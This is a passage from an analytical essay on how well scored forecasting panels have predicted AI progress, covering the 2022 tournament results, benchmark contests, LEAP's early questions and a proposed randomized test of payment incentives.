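A conditional forecast can also mislead when governments are more likely to intervene if AI is advancing quickly. Consider a forecaster with these beliefs.

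| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this case | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a deliberate slowdown | 80% | 0% |
| Chance of AGI by 2032 if there is no slowdown | 90% | 10% |

If no slowdown happens, progress has probably been slow. Cases without a slowdown make up 60% of the total (10% with fast progress and 50% with slow progress), so the chance of AGI in them is (0.1 × 90% + 0.5 × 10%)/0.6, or about 23%. Under a proper score that voids the question after a slowdown, a forecast of about 23% therefore has the best expected score.

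A minister who asks how likely AGI is if the government does nothing needs a different number, 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%. An organiser can ask forecasters for this number too but can't score it properly, because if governments do slow AI down, nobody will observe what would have happened otherwise.

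## Checking scored panels against what happened

A proper score rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, but their beliefs can still be wrong. Suppose two experts think a milestone has a 2% chance of being reached. One reports 2%, and the other reports 40% to get attention. If the milestone is reached, the second expert gets the better score. An organiser therefore can't tell from a few results who reported honestly, only whose forecasts were closer.

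### Four AI results that forecasters thought unlikely

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the institute's 2022 tournament on the 38 of its 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Three of the 38 were about AI models' scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

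| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One unlikely outcome doesn't make a forecast bad, because an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. Four unlikely outcomes are stronger evidence against the forecasts. If the questions were independent and the superforecasters' probabilities were right, all four outcomes would occur together about once in 32,000 times. Under the experts' probabilities, they would occur together about once in 500 times.

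But the questions weren't independent, since better language models raised all the results at once. In the extreme case, where a single cause decides all four questions, the chance of seeing all four outcomes is the lowest of the four probabilities, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. That is still strong evidence that both groups expected too little from AI, but much weaker than a chance of one in 32,000 would be.

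The tournament rewarded accuracy, so the superforecasters probably did believe that progress would be slow. Better incentives for honesty wouldn't have corrected that.

### The other questions

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

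Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

The experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did in both areas, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. AI experts may have done better because they understood AI, or because specialists tend to expect a lot from their own field, but we can't tell which from four related AI questions.

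The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on AI Impacts' first survey, cites a similar result from politics, where experts did worse than crude extrapolation. However, many of the tournament's questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both rules. The no-change rule would have missed all four AI results.

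Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual's forecasts. The medians may have beaten the no-change rule, but not trend extrapolation. Most participants underestimated AI, so taking the median couldn't correct that error.

### Contests about AI benchmarks

Forecasters had made the same mistake a year before the tournament. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest on AI benchmarks with superforecasters from Hypermind, a forecasting company. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the superforecasters predicted that the best MATH score in June 2022 would be 12.7%, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt writes that the true results were in the far right tail of the forecasts, and that he and other experts he talked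 to had also underestimated progress.

He then published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result, 86.4%, at the 66th. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that machine learning researchers were better calibrated in the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. Feedback may have helped the researchers, although two benchmarks are very little evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says experts underestimated progress more than the forecasters did, but the other review says Hypermind's superforecasters did worst.

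A record of accuracy also needs to show when people made their forecasts. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus users to predict the best score by 2025. The community's forecast is shown as 95%, close to the result of 94.8%. But the question stayed open for three years, until the day it resolved, so we can't learn much from the final forecast about what people expected in 2021.

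Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey in which 421 people forecast results for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
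| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters predicted benchmark results much more accurately than those of 2021 and 2022, with some forecasts too high and others too low. Their largest error was on revenue. Many respondents had assumed it would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold, even when measured from the true starting point of about $6.4 billion instead of the outdated figure of $4.7 billion.

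Errors in the benchmarks and the data can change how good a forecast looks. Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecaster's error. It also found it puzzling that scores on SWE-bench Verified hadn't come closer to 90%. A possible explanation comes from a later OpenAI audit, described by The Decoder, which implies that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. If so, the people who forecast 88% may have judged AI's abilities correctly without anticipating the faulty tests.

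### LEAP's early results

LEAP has few results so far, mostly about benchmarks. On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, the experts' median forecast for 2026 was 14%, but GPT-5.2 soon reached their forecast for 2030. The question uses the best score on any set of problems, so the Forecasting Research Institute says the answer will be at least 33%, which is GPT-5.2's score.

The miss may be smaller than it looks. A reader commented under the institute's post that the hard set contained only 15 problems, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. A model that can solve a fifth of such problems would get five or more out of 15 right about 16% of the time, and would do so at least once in four different sets about half the time. Only the best score counts, so luck tends to raise the result. Forecasters could have allowed for this, but then they would have been partly forecasting luck.

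The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours for METR's measure of task length at the end of 2026 also looks low, because the measure had already reached 3.1 hours in May. They had in effect expected it to double about every seven months. If it grew at that rate from May's level, it would reach about 6.6 hours by the end of the year. However, progress on this measure comes in jumps. If no model beats May's result by December, the experts' forecast will have been only 18 minutes too high.

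The median expert also predicted 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50%. Murphy and colleagues report that 23% of experts gave a central forecast of at least 90% on Tiers 1–3, the benchmark's easier levels. LEAP used 19% as the record in summer 2025, although Epoch AI lists 24% for OpenAI's earlier o3 model. The score of 40.7% at the end of 2025 was almost two-fifths of the way from 19% to 75%, with five years left.

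QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, a separate and harder set of problems. Tier 4 scores can't resolve that forecast, but this one makes it hard to believe that the best score on the easier problems will still be below 75% in 2030. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of its problems, so the Forecasting Research Institute may have to decide which version counts.

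### A disputed proof

LEAP also asked experts whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians have solved one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median forecasts as 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, the middle half of answers ran from 30% to 81%.

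In September 2026 OpenAI made a claim about one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. In October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same unreleased model, according to The Next Web. Neither announcement resolves LEAP's question. For a yes, Murphy and colleagues require credible reports by the Clay Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. The help counts as substantial only if a majority of five mathematicians from the field judge that the AI's part is original, important and probably could not have been produced without AI. Without credible reports from the institute, the answer is no.

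The criteria leave some doubt about what the Clay Institute has to report. Its rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and the prize, and in the one case so far, the gap was more than seven years. Many LEAP respondents with low forecasts argued that this delay makes a yes by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible. But the criteria refer to a report that a solution has been found, not to a prize, and the Clay Institute could presumably make such a report earlier. A proof published in late 2026 could not win the prize before late 2028, so the answer to the 2027 question could depend on whether such a report is enough.

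Suppose two experts both think AI has a 30% chance of producing a correct proof by the end of 2027. One thinks the question requires a prize and answers 0%. The other thinks it requires only a statement, gives that a 40% chance of coming in time, and answers 12%. Both answer honestly, so the difference between their scores will measure only how well they guessed the organiser's interpretation of the question. A reader who takes either number as an estimate of AI's mathematical ability will also be badly misled.

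An organiser can avoid this by waiting for mathematicians to check the proof, then resolving the question by the date the proof first appeared. That would delay the scores by years, but a correct proof from 2026 wouldn't count as a failure in 2027 just because mathematicians were still checking it.

### Why the 2016 survey can't serve as a control group

AI Impacts' first survey seems like a natural comparison for scored panels, because its respondents weren't paid for accuracy. They expected AI to reach many milestones within ten years, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* suggested using those forecasts to test the experts' reliability. Levermore (2023) did so for AI Impacts in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*.

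A difference in scores between the survey's forecasts and the 2022 tournament's can't be attributed to incentives. The survey asked published AI researchers about AI milestones, while the tournament asked superforecasters and several kinds of experts about AI, climate, weapons and other subjects. The tournament's participants had also seen six more years of AI progress and spent months discussing the questions.

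Differences in the questions alone can produce a large gap in scores. A perfect forecaster's average Brier score is 0.25 if every event has a true chance of 50%, but 0.0475 if every event has a true chance of 5%. An unpaid survey about uncertain milestones could therefore score five times worse than a paid tournament about unlikely disasters, even if its respondents were just as honest and well informed.

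### What early results can show about 2040

A panel's first results can make its forecasters look too cautious even when they aren't. Suppose a panel forecasts arrival dates for ten milestones, correctly giving each a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and two arrive by then. The organiser can't score the other eight dates yet, and scoring only the two that arrived makes the panel look too cautious because both came much earlier than its median dates. The organiser can correct for this by scoring all ten as yes-or-no questions about whether each milestone arrived by the end of 2026. Two out of ten matches the panel's 20% forecast.

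The same bias affects LEAP's early results. A forecast that is too low can be marked wrong as soon as the benchmark score passes it, but one that is too high can't be marked wrong until the deadline. The survey that Epoch AI examined avoided this problem because all its questions ended on the same date.

More AI questions also add less evidence when their errors are correlated. If the errors on every pair of questions have a correlation of 0.3, 40 questions provide about as much evidence as three independent ones, and even an unlimited number would provide only as much as 3.3.

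It is also unclear whether people who forecast the near future well are better guides to the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between the tournament participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risks, but that finding is about catastrophes, not AGI dates, and it combines participants' accuracy on all subjects. In a study closer to timelines, Murphy and colleagues compared members of LEAP's public panel who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly. Neither group consistently expected more AI progress than the other.

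Epoch AI has the most direct evidence. It found that respondents who expected AI to surpass people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. Its post suggests that one reason is that forecasters disagree about what benchmarks mean. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, have different timelines partly for this reason, so they could make identical forecasts for next year's scores and still be decades apart on AGI.

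These results give an organiser little reason to weight forecasts for 2050 by each forecaster's accuracy in 2026. They don't prove that short-term accuracy is useless, because a few dozen questions measure anyone's skill poorly and could hide a modest relationship.

A reader's estimate of the chance of AGI depends on how they interpret the tournament's four AI results. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI's existence by 2050, and experts gave 45.5%. A reader who trusted both groups equally would estimate 33%. The reader could then treat the four AI results as a test of which group understands AI. If the results count as one event, the experts' forecasts gave it 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters' did (8.6% against 2.3%), and the reader's estimate rises to 40%. If they count as four independent events, the estimate rises to 45%. If skill at forecasting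 benchmarks has nothing to do with skill at forecasting AGI, the estimate should stay at 33%.

The next results from the tournament are due in 2030. One question is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability, which would be strong evidence against the superforecasters' view. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given that outcome 99% and the experts 91%, a difference too small to count much against the experts' view.

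*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends holding frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and using the results to decide which kinds of forecaster to trust about later dates. More results would help, but the organiser should also ask the same people about two, five and ten years ahead, to see how quickly their advantage over other forecasters fades.

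### A direct test of incentives

To find out how scoring affects timeline forecasts, an organiser could randomly split a panel into two groups. The organiser would pay one group according to a proper score and the other a fixed fee equal to the scored group's average payment. Both groups would get the same questions, background information and resolution criteria. The organiser would assign people to groups only after they had agreed to take part, because otherwise those who dislike being scored might drop out of the scored group before the study began.

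Karger and colleagues ran a similar experiment online with members of the public, in which scoring improved median forecasts by 0.19 standard deviations. If the effect on AI experts is the same size, splitting LEAP's 339 experts into two groups of about 170 would give only about a 42% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. An 80% chance would require about 435 experts in each group. LEAP's 1,400 members of the public would be enough for that, but they may respond to incentives differently from people with careers in AI.

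Random assignment makes the two groups alike, but it doesn't remove luck from the outcomes. Suppose the scored group gives five related milestones a 30% chance each and the unscored group gives them 40%. If a sudden advance leads to all five, the unscored group looks more accurate, even if 30% was the better forecast. The organiser would have to repeat the test over several years and include questions that don't all depend on the pace of AI research.

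The organiser can also compare the two groups' answers before any of the questions resolve. If the median date for AGI is 2050 in the scored group and 2045 in the unscored group, and the gap is too large to be chance, the payment rule caused it. Comparing the answers of company employees, campaigners and academics within each group would show whether scoring matters most for people with a stake in the result. The gap wouldn't show which date is right, and it could arise because scored experts tried harder as well as because they answered more honestly. Giving everyone the same briefing and a fixed amount of time would reduce differences in effort.

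If the two groups gave the same AGI date, that could mean that experts are honest without being scored, or that nobody cares about a payment due in 2050. A third group with a payment ten times as large would help distinguish these explanations, and the short-term questions would show whether the scored experts respond to money at all.
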